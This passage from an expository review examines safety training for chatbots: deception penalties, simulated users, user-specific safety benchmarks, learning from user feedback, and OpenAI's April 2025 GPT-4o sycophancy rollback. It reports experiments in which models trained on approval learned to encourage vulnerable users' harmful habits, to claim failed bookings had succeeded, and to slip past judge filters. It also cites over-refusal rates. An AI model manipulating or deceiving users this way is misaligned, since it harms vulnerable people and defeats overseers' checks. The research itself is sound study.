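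The 77.6% reduction also depends on where the scale puts its zero. Abdulhai and colleagues say that raw scores in the house task generally run from −1 to 0.5 before rescaling. If the rescaling is linear, no change in the accuracy of a buyer's beliefs gives a score of about 0.67. The Instruct model's score of 0.49 would then mean that its buyers already ended up better informed on average, and PPO's 0.11 would mean that the trained seller corrected more false beliefs per message. That is still an improvement, but calling it 77.6% less deception would be misleading.

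### What this penalty would miss outside the task

In the house task, the trainers know all five facts that matter. The measure depends on such a list, and errors in the list produce wrong rewards. One of the paper's examples treats it as true that cutting out all carbohydrates boosts energy. When the nutritionist says that many people do better with a balanced diet, the conversation is scored as moderately deceptive. This score is correct by the rules of the task, but training on it would penalise sensible advice.

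Dividing by the number of messages creates another weakness. A seller who leaves the buyer with two new false beliefs scores 0.5 over four messages and 0.25 over eight, so a model could lower its penalty by misleading people more slowly.

The most serious gap for the slow harms is that the penalty covers only changes in belief. If a user arrives convinced that he has worked out faster-than-light travel and leaves equally convinced, the score is 0, even if the chatbot agreed with him enthusiastically for hours. A penalty on how far his beliefs are from the truth at the end would catch this, but it would also penalise the model for failing to persuade people who don't want to be persuaded, and might teach it to push too hard.

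### Training a simulated user to pass for a real one

All of this training depends on how the simulated user behaves. Language models are trained to be agreeable, and they tend to play agreeable users, who rarely get angry, confused or bored. A chatbot that trains with them gets little practice with people who do.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, try to fix this with conversations from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the users in up to 160,000 sessions. They then trained a discriminator, a smaller model that reads a session and estimates after each user message the probability $p_t$ that the user is real. Each simulated message gets the reward

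$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

A message that lowers the discriminator's estimate from 50% to 20% gets a reward of −1.39, so the rewards show which messages revealed that the user was simulated. DIAL takes the two worst messages in a session, samples eight alternatives for each, and forms preference pairs from the best and worst. It keeps a pair only if the better message has a positive reward and the worse one a negative reward, then trains the simulator on these pairs with DPO. A new discriminator then learns to detect the improved simulator. Zhu and colleagues ran this cycle three times.

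The process resembles the attacker and defender games, but here the adversary improves the user's side of the conversation while the chatbot stays the same. Jaques describes a related method, Generative Adversarial Post Training, which uses an adversary to keep a language model's own output realistic and varied.

### How realistic the simulated users became

In one of several tests of realism, Zhu and colleagues had four team members view pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and pick the real one. They were right 67% of the time before the adversarial training and 55% after three rounds, compared with 50% for guessing. The drop suggests that the simulated sessions became more realistic, but with only 100 pairs per simulator, it could partly be due to chance.

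The discriminators were better than people at detecting simulated users, especially in longer sessions. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a discriminator's score after the first turn fell from 0.24 to 0.06 over the three rounds. Its score after the tenth turn fell from 0.80 to 0.34, so the simulated users were still fairly easy to detect at that length. This is a problem for training against harms that develop only over long conversations.

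In a more practical test, Zhu and colleagues checked whether a simulated user exposes the same faults in a chatbot as real people do. They had GPT-5 flag problems such as dismissive replies, bad advice, sycophancy and failures to follow the crisis protocol, then compared the rate of problems in simulated and real sessions across 14 versions of the chatbot. The correlation was 0.53 before the adversarial training, 0.82 after two rounds and 0.78 after three. When GPT-4o played the user without fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.48 and problems were much rarer than with real people.

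GPT-5's labels are only a rough guide to what went wrong. In 100 real sessions, a human reviewer agreed with 45% of the problems GPT-5 flagged, and many of the disagreements were about sycophancy and lack of empathy. GPT-5 missed 14% of the problems the reviewer found, mostly subtle ones that build up over many turns.

The simulator also reads a summary of the real session it is re-enacting. This keeps it on topic but also reveals roughly how the conversation with the original chatbot went. Training requires predicting how the same person would have reacted to a different reply, and a simulator that follows the summary closely may not change its reactions enough. The correlation across 14 chatbots is some evidence that the simulator reacts to differences between them, but it concerns average rates of problems, not what happens to any one person.

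The most direct evidence on training comes from a failed attempt to reduce the rate of problems. The company used DPO to train three chatbots on problem conversations that its simulator had generated. The table shows the percentage of chatbot messages with a problem.

| Chatbot | Simulated users: untrained → trained | Real users: untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.65 → 3.25 | 2.71 → 3.56 |
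| B | 2.42 → 2.87 | 2.32 → 2.64 |
| C | 1.78 → 2.13 | 1.54 → 1.42 |

Zhu and colleagues present this as a success for the simulator because it correctly predicted that the training wouldn't work. That is true for chatbot A, the only one whose rate changed by a statistically significant amount among real users, and a company testing with simulated users would have been right not to release it. They also say that all three chatbots' rates moved in the same direction in both settings, but C's rose with simulated users and fell slightly with real ones.

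A company that relied on these simulated users to train its chatbots would have made at least one of the chatbots worse. However, the simulated test used the simulator from before the adversarial rounds, and the chatbots learned from fixed preference pairs instead of live conversations. Better simulators or multi-turn reinforcement learning might therefore do better. Zhu and colleagues leave training chatbots with the improved simulators to future work, and note that developers could use realistic simulated users to train chatbots for engagement at the expense of users' well-being.

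## When the same answer is safe for one person and harmful for another

A strict fasting plan that is harmless to most healthy adults could cause a relapse in someone recovering from an eating disorder, so protecting that person requires a safety standard that depends on the user.

### What user-specific safety means

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a reply as user-specifically unsafe if it fulfils the request and is safe for the general population but puts a particular group of users at risk. A model has user-specific safety if it recognises such a reply and refuses to give it.

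To put the first part in symbols, write $h(x,y,u)$ for the expected harm if user $u$ acts on reply $y$ to message $x$, and $h_{\max}$ for the most harm that is acceptable. The reply is user-specifically unsafe for $u$ if

$$h(x,y,u)>h_{\max}\quad\text{while}\quad h(x,y,u')\le h_{\max}\ \text{ for most other users }u'$$

The fasting plan meets this condition. Bomb instructions don't, because they are over the limit whoever asks.

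The requirement to refuse is more debatable, because a gentler meal plan or a question about the user's health would also avoid the harm without a refusal. In and colleagues also count harm to other people, for example when someone with a conviction for arson asks how to start a fire quickly. The danger there depends on what the person intends, which is much harder to establish than a medical condition.

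User-specific safety is different from taste, since someone recovering from an eating disorder may well prefer a strict fasting plan that could harm them. It is also different from disagreement about what is offensive, because two people can agree on every fact about a joke and still disagree about whether a chatbot should tell it. Doctors who disagree about whether the fasting plan is dangerous for a patient will often agree once they both know her history.

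### The argument for adapting to the user

The case for adapting the standard to each user has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The risk of a reply depends on who acts on it.
2. Any single standard is therefore too lax for some people or too strict for others.
3. A system can learn the facts that make the difference, and act on them.
4. So the system should adapt its standard to the user.

### How much the risk varies

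In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) kept the answers the same and changed only the user information given to the judge, OpenAI's o3 model. Using Reddit posts, they wrote questions that anyone might ask about health and money, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. o3 rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a particular client.

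The answers scored about 5, or safe, for a generic user. The same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable clients, and this drop appeared with all three models and on both subjects. For clients with medium vulnerability, scores fell by about a point on health answers and hardly changed on financial ones. Scores for clients with low vulnerability were between 5 and 6.

No experts checked o3's ratings. A judge model given a description of someone who is poor, ill and alone may lower its rating of almost any answer, so the size of the drop is uncertain. It is much easier to believe that ratings should drop, since advice that is safe for one patient can harm another, which is why doctors ask about a patient's history.

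### Whether one cautious standard would be enough

Developers could set one standard strict enough for the most vulnerable users, but if the model refused to write any fasting plans, healthy adults would lose something useful. A warning such as "Don't do this if you have had an eating disorder" would inconvenience them much less, and it can protect some readers without the model having any information about them. A single standard therefore need not fail anyone where the danger is mild and people can be expected to heed a warning.

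Warnings are unlikely to be enough for serious risks. The answers Kempermann and colleagues collected contained whatever cautions these models normally give, and the judge took safeguards into account, but the answers scored only 3 for highly vulnerable clients. Someone with an eating disorder may also read the warning and fast anyway.

A model can also be too strict and too lax at the same time. U-SafeBench, the test that In and colleagues built, has 157 user profiles describing medical conditions and criminal records, and 1,507 requests that are risky for the person in the profile. Another 429 requests come with a harmless profile, such as that of a healthy adult with no criminal record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model and the safest of the 18 tested, refused only 63.8% of the risky requests but also refused 30.5% of the harmless ones.

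On average, the 18 models refused 18.6% of the risky requests and 18.4% of the harmless ones. The two sets probably contain different mixes of requests, so the similar rates don't necessarily mean that the models ignored the profiles. The published averages imply that about three-quarters of the risky requests were instructions to an automated agent, such as shopping orders. The models refused only 9.9% of these instructions, compared with 43.1% of the risky questions. An order for beer, for example, is risky if the customer is pregnant, but a model can detect this only by checking the profile.

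### Learning the relevant facts

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, measured how much replies improve when a model knows about the user. Their test, PENGUIN, contains 14,000 scenarios on health, money, relationships and four other parts of life. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Each scenario pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with up to ten facts about the person asking, including age, job, current emotion, mental health and any history of self-harm. Six models answered each question with and without these facts. GPT-4o, which always saw the facts, scored both sets of replies from 1 to 5.

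The average score rose from 2.79 without the facts to 4.00 with them, which Wu and colleagues report as a 43.2% improvement. GPT-4o's scores correlated strongly (0.92) with those of human raters on a sample of 350 cases, so the improvement is probably real. But the score doesn't measure safety alone, because it averages ratings for sensitivity to risk, empathy, and fit with the user's circumstances. A model can hardly fit its reply to circumstances it doesn't know, so some of the gain is built into the measure. A more empathetic reply can also score higher without being any safer.

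In PENGUIN, the model gets the facts for free. The researchers also built RAISE, a system that gets them by asking. RAISE involves no training, so it works even with models whose weights are secret. If $q$ is the user's question and $\mathcal{U}_\pi$ is the set of facts obtained by asking in the order $\pi$, RAISE looks for the order that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\text{Safety}(q,\mathcal{U}_\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\mathcal{U}_\pi|\le B$$

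where $B$ is the largest number of questions allowed. The search takes place in advance, on sample queries. It tries different orders, scores the replies that result, and spends more of its later attempts on the orders that have done well. When a real query arrives, RAISE finds similar sample queries and uses their stored orders as a guide to what to ask. After each answer, the model judges whether it knows enough to reply safely. For the fasting plan, it might ask about mental health, learn about the eating disorder, and stop there.

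The six models averaged 2.86 without RAISE. Letting them ask questions and decide when to stop raised the average to 3.56, and adding the planned order raised it to 3.77, with an average of 2.7 questions per user. The average total improvement was 31.6%, though the paper's abstract describes it as "up to" 31.6%, and one model gained 45%. About three-quarters of the gain came from asking questions at all, which is encouraging because asking is much simpler than planning.

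In these tests, the answers came from the written profiles, so they were always available and matched the profile the judge saw. A real user who asks for career advice and gets a question about self-harm may lie or leave. RAISE also doesn't show that training is needed. It would be useful to compare it with a model trained to ask questions, for example by the curiosity reward.

Users might also volunteer the facts. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts about the client to the message. Professionals ranked 14 kinds of fact by how much they mattered for safe advice, and regular users of language models ranked the same kinds by how likely they would be to mention them. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones.

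This disclosure helped a little, raising scores for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4. That is still about a point below what a judge without the profile would have given. The remaining gap may be because the judge had information the model lacked, or because the model made poor use of the information it had. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Its participants also reported only what they thought they would disclose. In a real conversation they may disclose less, for example by not mentioning an eating disorder they hide from their family.

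### Acting on the facts

A model can fail to account for a danger the user has already mentioned. *CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten leading models for this in short conversations. In the first message, the user mentions a severe allergy, a phobia, a physical limitation or a trauma, along with three unimportant facts. After some trivia questions, the user excitedly asks in the fifth message whether to do something that would be dangerous for them. A model passes if its answer takes the danger into account, even if it doesn't advise against the activity. The equivalent for the diet example would be a user who mentions an eating disorder at the start and later asks about booking a fasting retreat.

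All the models did significantly worse when the user added that someone else, such as a partner, loved the activity, and they generally got worse with each additional person who wanted to go. Mentioning three people with unrelated preferences had a much smaller effect. The models more likely gave too much weight to what other people wanted than lost track of the first message. If they had lost track of it, the unrelated preferences should have lowered performance about as much.

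OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, had the same biases. Telling the models to consider the user's personal risks and constraints improved the results significantly, while telling them to be "helpful and harmless" did not.

In and colleagues also got better results by prompting each model to write guidelines about what it should not tell the particular user, and then to reply with those guidelines in view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals of risky requests rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, and its refusals of harmless ones fell from 30.5% to 25.4%. The model evidently already contained much of the knowledge it needed but didn't apply it without prompting. Most of the other models gained less and a few got worse, and the average over 15 models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%. Newer models may need less prompting. Weaker models probably need more than a prompt, and training has more to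 offer them.

### SafeCRS: training on user-specific constraints

In *SafeCRS*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to respect personal constraints when recommending films and games in conversation. A film about suicide, like the fasting plan, is safe for most people, but the film may harm someone with a history of self-harm.

SafeCRS bases its user-dependent cost on published content ratings instead of the user's past choices. For films, Hao and colleagues defined 20 sensitivities, such as an aversion to gore. The film site IMDb's parents' guide describes each film's severity in five categories, which they converted to scores $s_i$ from 0 to 3. Each sensitivity $t$ has a weight $w_i(t)$ for each category, and the risk of film $m$ is

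$$\text{risk}(m,t)=\max\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i(t)\,s_i(m)}{3\sum_i w_i(t)},\;\text{trigger}(m,t)\right)$$

The trigger is 1 if DoesTheDogDie, a website where viewers list upsetting content, reports something that a person with this sensitivity wants to avoid, and 0 otherwise. Aversion to gore has a weight of 1 on violence and 0.3 on frightening scenes. A film that scores 3 for violence and 1 for frightening scenes therefore has a risk of at least 3.3/3.9, or about 0.85. A risk of 0.66 or more counts as unsafe.

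The first stage of training is supervised fine-tuning. The researchers took lists of recommendations from GPT-4o and removed the items that were unsafe for the user. The model then learned to name the user's sensitivity, say which items it was leaving out, and list the rest.

The second stage is a form of reinforcement learning similar to GRPO. The model writes eight lists for each conversation, and each list gets three rewards. A film adds 1 if it matches a recommendation in the original Reddit discussion. An unsafe film in position $k$ subtracts $1/\log_2(k+1)$, which is 1 at the top of the list and 0.29 in tenth place. The third reward is a bonus for listing exactly ten films. Training normalises each reward separately before adding them, because matches are rare and the other rewards could otherwise outweigh them.

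The table shows results for the first five recommendations, in per cent. "Unsafe" is the share that violated the user's constraint, and "found" is the share of the reference recommendations that the model listed.

| Model | Films: unsafe | Films: found | Games: unsafe | Games: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no extra training | 35.1 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 21.8 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
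| Llama 3.1 8B, first stage | 2.2 | 7.4 | 3.2 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both stages | 1.2 | 7.7 | 1.9 | 27.0 |

For films, most of the drop in unsafe recommendations came in the first stage. In the second stage, the reward for matches had a weight of 30 and the safety penalty had a weight of only 0.1. Unsafe recommendations may have kept falling because most of the matching films had already passed the safety filter, so rewarding matches also favoured safe films.

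The comparison with GPT-5.2 is unfairly favourable to SafeCRS, because the trained models had learned where the rating formula separates safe from unsafe, while GPT-5.2 had only a general request in the conversation, such as one to avoid excessive gore. Human annotators judged that about 0.4% of the recommendations from two SafeCRS models broke the constraint, but they didn't rate GPT-5.2's recommendations. Hao and colleagues say that the supposedly safe reference films rarely conflict with the constraint, but in another check, on 50 test conversations, the annotators found that these films respected it in only 74% of cases. The ratings evidently miss some things that people notice.

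SafeCRS is good evidence that training can make a model follow a personal constraint without making it less useful. But SafeCRS inserts the constraint as a sentence in the user's own message, so the user is asking for protection. When the researchers assigned sensitivities for the first stage, they also avoided any that conflicted with what the user explicitly wanted. The person recovering from an eating disorder asks for something that may harm them, and SafeCRS doesn't train for that conflict. Diet advice also has no equivalent of the film ratings, because an equivalent would have to score every possible reply for every medical condition.

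### Who sets the standard

Even if a system could predict each user's risk exactly, someone would still have to choose $h_{\max}$. Two doctors may agree that a fasting plan carries a 5% chance of relapse but disagree about whether a patient should be free to take that chance.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains an unusually large number of judgements about what is unsafe in a conversation. In one part of the dataset, 123 Americans from different age and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They answered questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. The researchers removed careless raters, which left 104. Some groups agreed among themselves more than others did. Latino raters had the highest agreement on one measure, and white raters had the highest on two others.

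Most safety datasets have only three to five raters per conversation, which hides this disagreement. If 40% of people consider a conversation unsafe, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will still call it safe about 68% of the time, so the label depends on who rated it. More raters would make the label more stable, but the 40% would still disagree with it. Aroyo and colleagues therefore keep the whole distribution of answers. Their raters judged the conversations in general, not the danger to a particular user, so a model can't learn from the data who should avoid fasting.

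Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, argue that developers already personalise their models, but to the wrong people. Most RLHF relies on fewer than 100 crowdworkers, and about 20 people supplied some 80% of the feedback in Bai and colleagues' study. Kirk and colleagues propose making personalisation explicit and dividing the decisions into three tiers. National or international rules set limits that nobody can change. The model's provider adds its own restrictions and requirements within those limits. Users then adapt the model to themselves within both sets of limits.

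In the diet example, the law might forbid chatbots from encouraging self-starvation, the company might require the chatbot to ask about the user's health before giving a fasting plan, and a user might ask never to see calorie counts. This division is sensible for values and style. It is less helpful when a user's own choice is dangerous, because the tiers don't settle how far a company should go to protect an adult from what they ask for.

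### Objections to adapting the standard

A model that treats people differently because of their health can easily become paternalistic. By In and colleagues' definition, it should refuse to order margarita ingredients for someone with depression. Most adults with depression would reasonably resent this, and the drink may be for a guest. A model can also adapt without refusing. To pass CURATe, it only has to show that it has considered the danger, which leaves the decision to the user. For the fasting plan, the model could explain the risk of relapse and offer regular meals instead. Withholding the strict plan as well is easier to justify than refusing the margarita order, because the harm can be severe and the illness itself may be driving the request.

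Adapting to the user may also mean stereotyping them. Most people with an arson conviction who ask how to light a fire quickly presumably want to cook or keep warm. Kirk and colleagues list profiling among the risks of personalised models. A system that guesses who has an eating disorder from age and sex would lecture many healthy young women and miss many men who have one. It can avoid this by asking everyone who wants a fasting plan the same question about their health. The PENGUIN results suggest that this would lose little, because when models got only one fact about the user, a fact about emotion or mental health improved the scores much more than some other facts.

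The three most useful facts in PENGUIN were current emotion, mental health and history of self-harm, which are also among the most private. RAISE reduces the intrusion by asking two or three questions instead of ten, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it gives every question the same weight. A question about self-harm should count for more than one about someone's job. The model could also ask for less detail. A yes to "Is there any medical reason why you shouldn't restrict food?" is enough to rule out the strict plan, and the system can delete the answer when the conversation ends.

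Some profiles will be wrong, especially if the system infers them instead of asking. Suppose 2% of users have had an eating disorder, and the system recognises 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, it flags 18 correctly and 49 wrongly, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags have never had an eating disorder. A gentle question does them little harm, but a refusal or a permanent note in their profile could harm them more.

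Users can also lie about themselves. Developers can limit the damage by letting personal facts make the model more cautious but never less, provided that adding those facts doesn't itself weaken the model's safeguards, as it sometimes can. Someone who conceals an eating disorder would then get the same reply as a stranger, and someone who falsely claims to have one would get gentler advice than they need. But under this rule, adaptation can't help people for whom the general standard is too strict, such as a pharmacist who needs exact details about a dangerous drug. To give pharmacists those details without also giving them to poisoners, the system would need facts that it can verify, for example through accounts that a hospital gives only to its staff.

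## What happens when a model is rewarded for its users' approval

Adapting replies to a user's health or circumstances requires facts that a system may not have. Developers could avoid this problem by letting users judge the replies. Services such as ChatGPT already collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free and come from the people the replies are meant for.

A rating records what a user approves of now, which isn't always what serves them. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may give a strict fasting plan a thumbs-up today and relapse a month later, but training will still reward the plan. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why approval and benefit can differ. People like replies that support what they already believe, they rate a reply before its consequences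 appear, and they can't see everything the chatbot did. A few users may also reward harmful replies on purpose.

### Learning from users' corrections

Users also give feedback by asking again. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 26.5% of user messages retried an earlier request with feedback, such as a complaint that an essay was too short, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. A correction is more useful for training than a rating because it shows what the user wanted changed.

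RLHI (reinforcement learning from human interaction) has two versions. In the first, the model rewrites its reply using the user's follow-up, and the original and the rewrite form a preference pair. The second is for requests that got no follow-up. The model writes 64 replies, and a reward model scores them using a "persona", a list of up to five points about how the user likes to be answered, drawn from their past messages. The best and worst replies form the pair. Both versions then train the model on these pairs using DPO, with the persona in the prompt.

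The rewrites came from conversations with 1,268 users. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from Llama 3.1 8B to avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's output. The users were correcting ChatGPT's replies, so some of the corrections probably don't fit the new ones.

OpenAI's o3 compared each trained model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones, using conversations from 100 users. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won. "Overall" is o3's prediction of which reply the user would prefer.

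| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Personalisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites made without seeing the user's follow-up | 52.5 | 46.3 |
| Reward model that ignores the user | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| RLHI, rewrites from follow-ups | 54.6 | 52.0 |
| RLHI, rewards based on the persona | 61.0 | 51.3 |

Most of the overall gain appears even without any information about the user, though the persona clearly helps with personalisation. Ten people who compared replies preferred both RLHI models to the untrained Llama about 73% of the time. Data from many users worked better than the same amount from ten users.

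Without a filter to remove low-quality pairs, the first version of RLHI improved only about a tenth as much on the user-based tests. Some users had given harmful feedback or contradicted their earlier requests.

User feedback works best when users approve of what benefits them. In a separate experiment, simulated users pointed out the faulty step in each of 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, without giving the right answer. Training on the corrected solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

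Jin and colleagues report no safety tests. They told the model to follow safety guidelines when rewriting, even if the user suggested otherwise, and they dropped rewrites that the reward model scored below the original. But the reward model was given the persona, and o3 was judging on the user's behalf, so neither is an independent check on whether a reply was good for the user.

They trained on fixed data and expect larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations. Such a model's replies would also influence the feedback it learns from. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that such a system could gradually shift people's preferences towards ones that suit a company or a political cause.

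### Why it pays to manipulate only a few users

Suppose every user approves of 60% of honest replies. The 2% of users who are vulnerable to manipulative replies approve of 90% of them, while other users approve of only 20%. The table shows approval rates in per cent.

| Policy | Vulnerable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60 | 60 | 60.0 |
| Manipulates everyone | 90 | 20 | 21.4 |
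| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 90 | 60 | 60.6 |

Any developer would notice the disaster if a model manipulated all its users, but manipulating only the vulnerable ones raises the average rating by 0.6 points. An A/B test, which gives two versions of a model to random groups of users, would need about 100,000 ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A developer who detected it would count it as an improvement.

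Training can exploit the difference much more easily, because it changes the replies to each kind of user separately. If the reward is the approval rate and $\tau=0.1$, then by the exact solution of the RLHF objective, training multiplies the odds of a manipulative reply by $e^{0.3/0.1}\approx 20$ for users the model can recognise as vulnerable and divides them by $e^{0.4/0.1}\approx 55$ for everyone else. Neither factor depends on the 2% share of vulnerable users. A smaller share means fewer examples to learn from, but a large service can make up for that with more conversations.

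The model doesn't have to be certain who is vulnerable. If the probability is $v$, manipulation wins more approval on average when

$$0.9\,v+0.2\,(1-v)>0.6,\qquad\text{that is, when } v>\tfrac{4}{7}\approx 57\%$$

If the initial chance that a user is vulnerable is 2%, this requires evidence about 65 times as likely to come from a vulnerable user as from anyone else. A stored note that the user always trusts the chatbot over their own judgement might be strong enough evidence.

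### The targeted-manipulation experiments

Williams and colleagues tested whether training on approval produces this behaviour. They started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a 2024 model that had already had safety training, and built four kinds of conversation with simulated users.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
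| Booking assistance | Asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | To say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Reveals a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another model wrote roughly 128,000 different openings. After each reply, a language model playing the user rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on these using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single replies labelled good or bad instead of from pairs. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

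At first, harmful replies could win the approval of all the simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Vulnerable users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits, while the others rewarded it for advice that would help them. Each user had a short profile, like one an assistant might keep in its memory. The profiles described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

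Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. The researchers' online summary, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reports that the rate of harm to vulnerable users was almost the same however many of them there were, as expected from the calculation above.

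In one example, a simulated restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether to take some to get through his shifts. The model answering him was trained in a run in which 10% of users were vulnerable. It tells him to take the drug when his profile describes him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but encourages him to stay off it when his profile describes him as open to other ways of managing stress.

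A model can learn to target vulnerable users even if their profiles don't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests where half the users were vulnerable, the model learned to manipulate people who liked red and not people who liked blue when colour preference was the only clue to vulnerability. When both groups had identical openings and no profile, only their later messages distinguished them. The model still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Removing stored profiles would therefore not reliably prevent targeting, and a model can also harm other users by mistaking them for vulnerable ones. Such mistakes would probably be rarer with fewer vulnerable users, since the model would need stronger evidence of vulnerability before manipulation increased its expected reward.

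On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored close to the original model, and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. The test questions contain none of the clues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Asking the model to reason before replying didn't help much either, because it nearly always produced reasons why the harmful advice was in the user's interest.

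These results depend on simulated users whom the researchers set up to reward harm. The booking tool failed every time, and in the action-advice setting, users who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. Conversations had only one or two turns of feedback, because training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten. The experiments show that a model can learn to identify and exploit users who reward harm, but they don't measure how many real users do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures manipulation with human participants in the US, the UK and India, on public policy, finance and health, but doesn't study what happens when a model is trained on their approval.

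### What safety data and judge models changed

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to every round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, the model still learned much of the harmful behaviour. In the therapy setting, the safety data improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests without reducing the harm, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

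They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In another version, they used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. These methods often reduced the harm, but none solved the problem.

In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to lie that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, when asked for film festival tickets, it suggested that reading subtitles for several films might be tiring. The judge missed this even though it could see the tool's error message and had been instructed that hiding errors counts as deception. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, since the incentive to manipulate remains after each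 tactic is blocked.

The therapy setting failed for a different reason. The judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned from the mild ones that got through. If slightly indulgent replies consistently earn higher ratings than firm ones, training can make the model more and more indulgent until it encourages outright harm. By the end, the judge was rejecting almost all the therapy conversations. Filtering out every harmful example is therefore not enough if slightly indulgent replies still earn higher ratings in the examples that remain.

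Using the same judge to block replies after training might work better in the therapy setting, where it could recognise most harmful replies. It would still miss the subtler manipulation in the booking and advice settings. A penalty on false beliefs, like the one Abdulhai and colleagues used, could catch a lie about a booking but not encouragement to gamble that contains no false claim.

Someone in Carroll's audience suggested training a model to identify vulnerable users and leave out their feedback. Carroll thought this might be possible because the trained model's reasoning sometimes named the trait it was exploiting. But developers would have to find the right trait, and the colour experiment showed that it could be something nobody would think to check. Using paid annotators avoids part of this problem because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its reply.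 It can still exploit weaknesses that annotators share, but not those of a particular annotator.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act impulsively.

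The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI didn't publish a test of the update without the new reward, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

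OpenAI had only weak warning signs before release. Results from its offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users, though they also covered subjects such as suicide and health. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

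The A/B tests were a poor check on this particular training. They measured ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and the new reward came from the same kind of ratings. If flattery raises ratings, it raises both the training reward and the test score.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

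OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try new versions early. It didn't promise to stop using ratings, though Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

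This case shows that a large company can misread its users' approval. OpenAI described a general shift in behaviour and did not say whether vulnerable users got worse replies, so the case is not evidence of targeting. A general shift is easier to notice than targeting, yet OpenAI missed this one until after the release.

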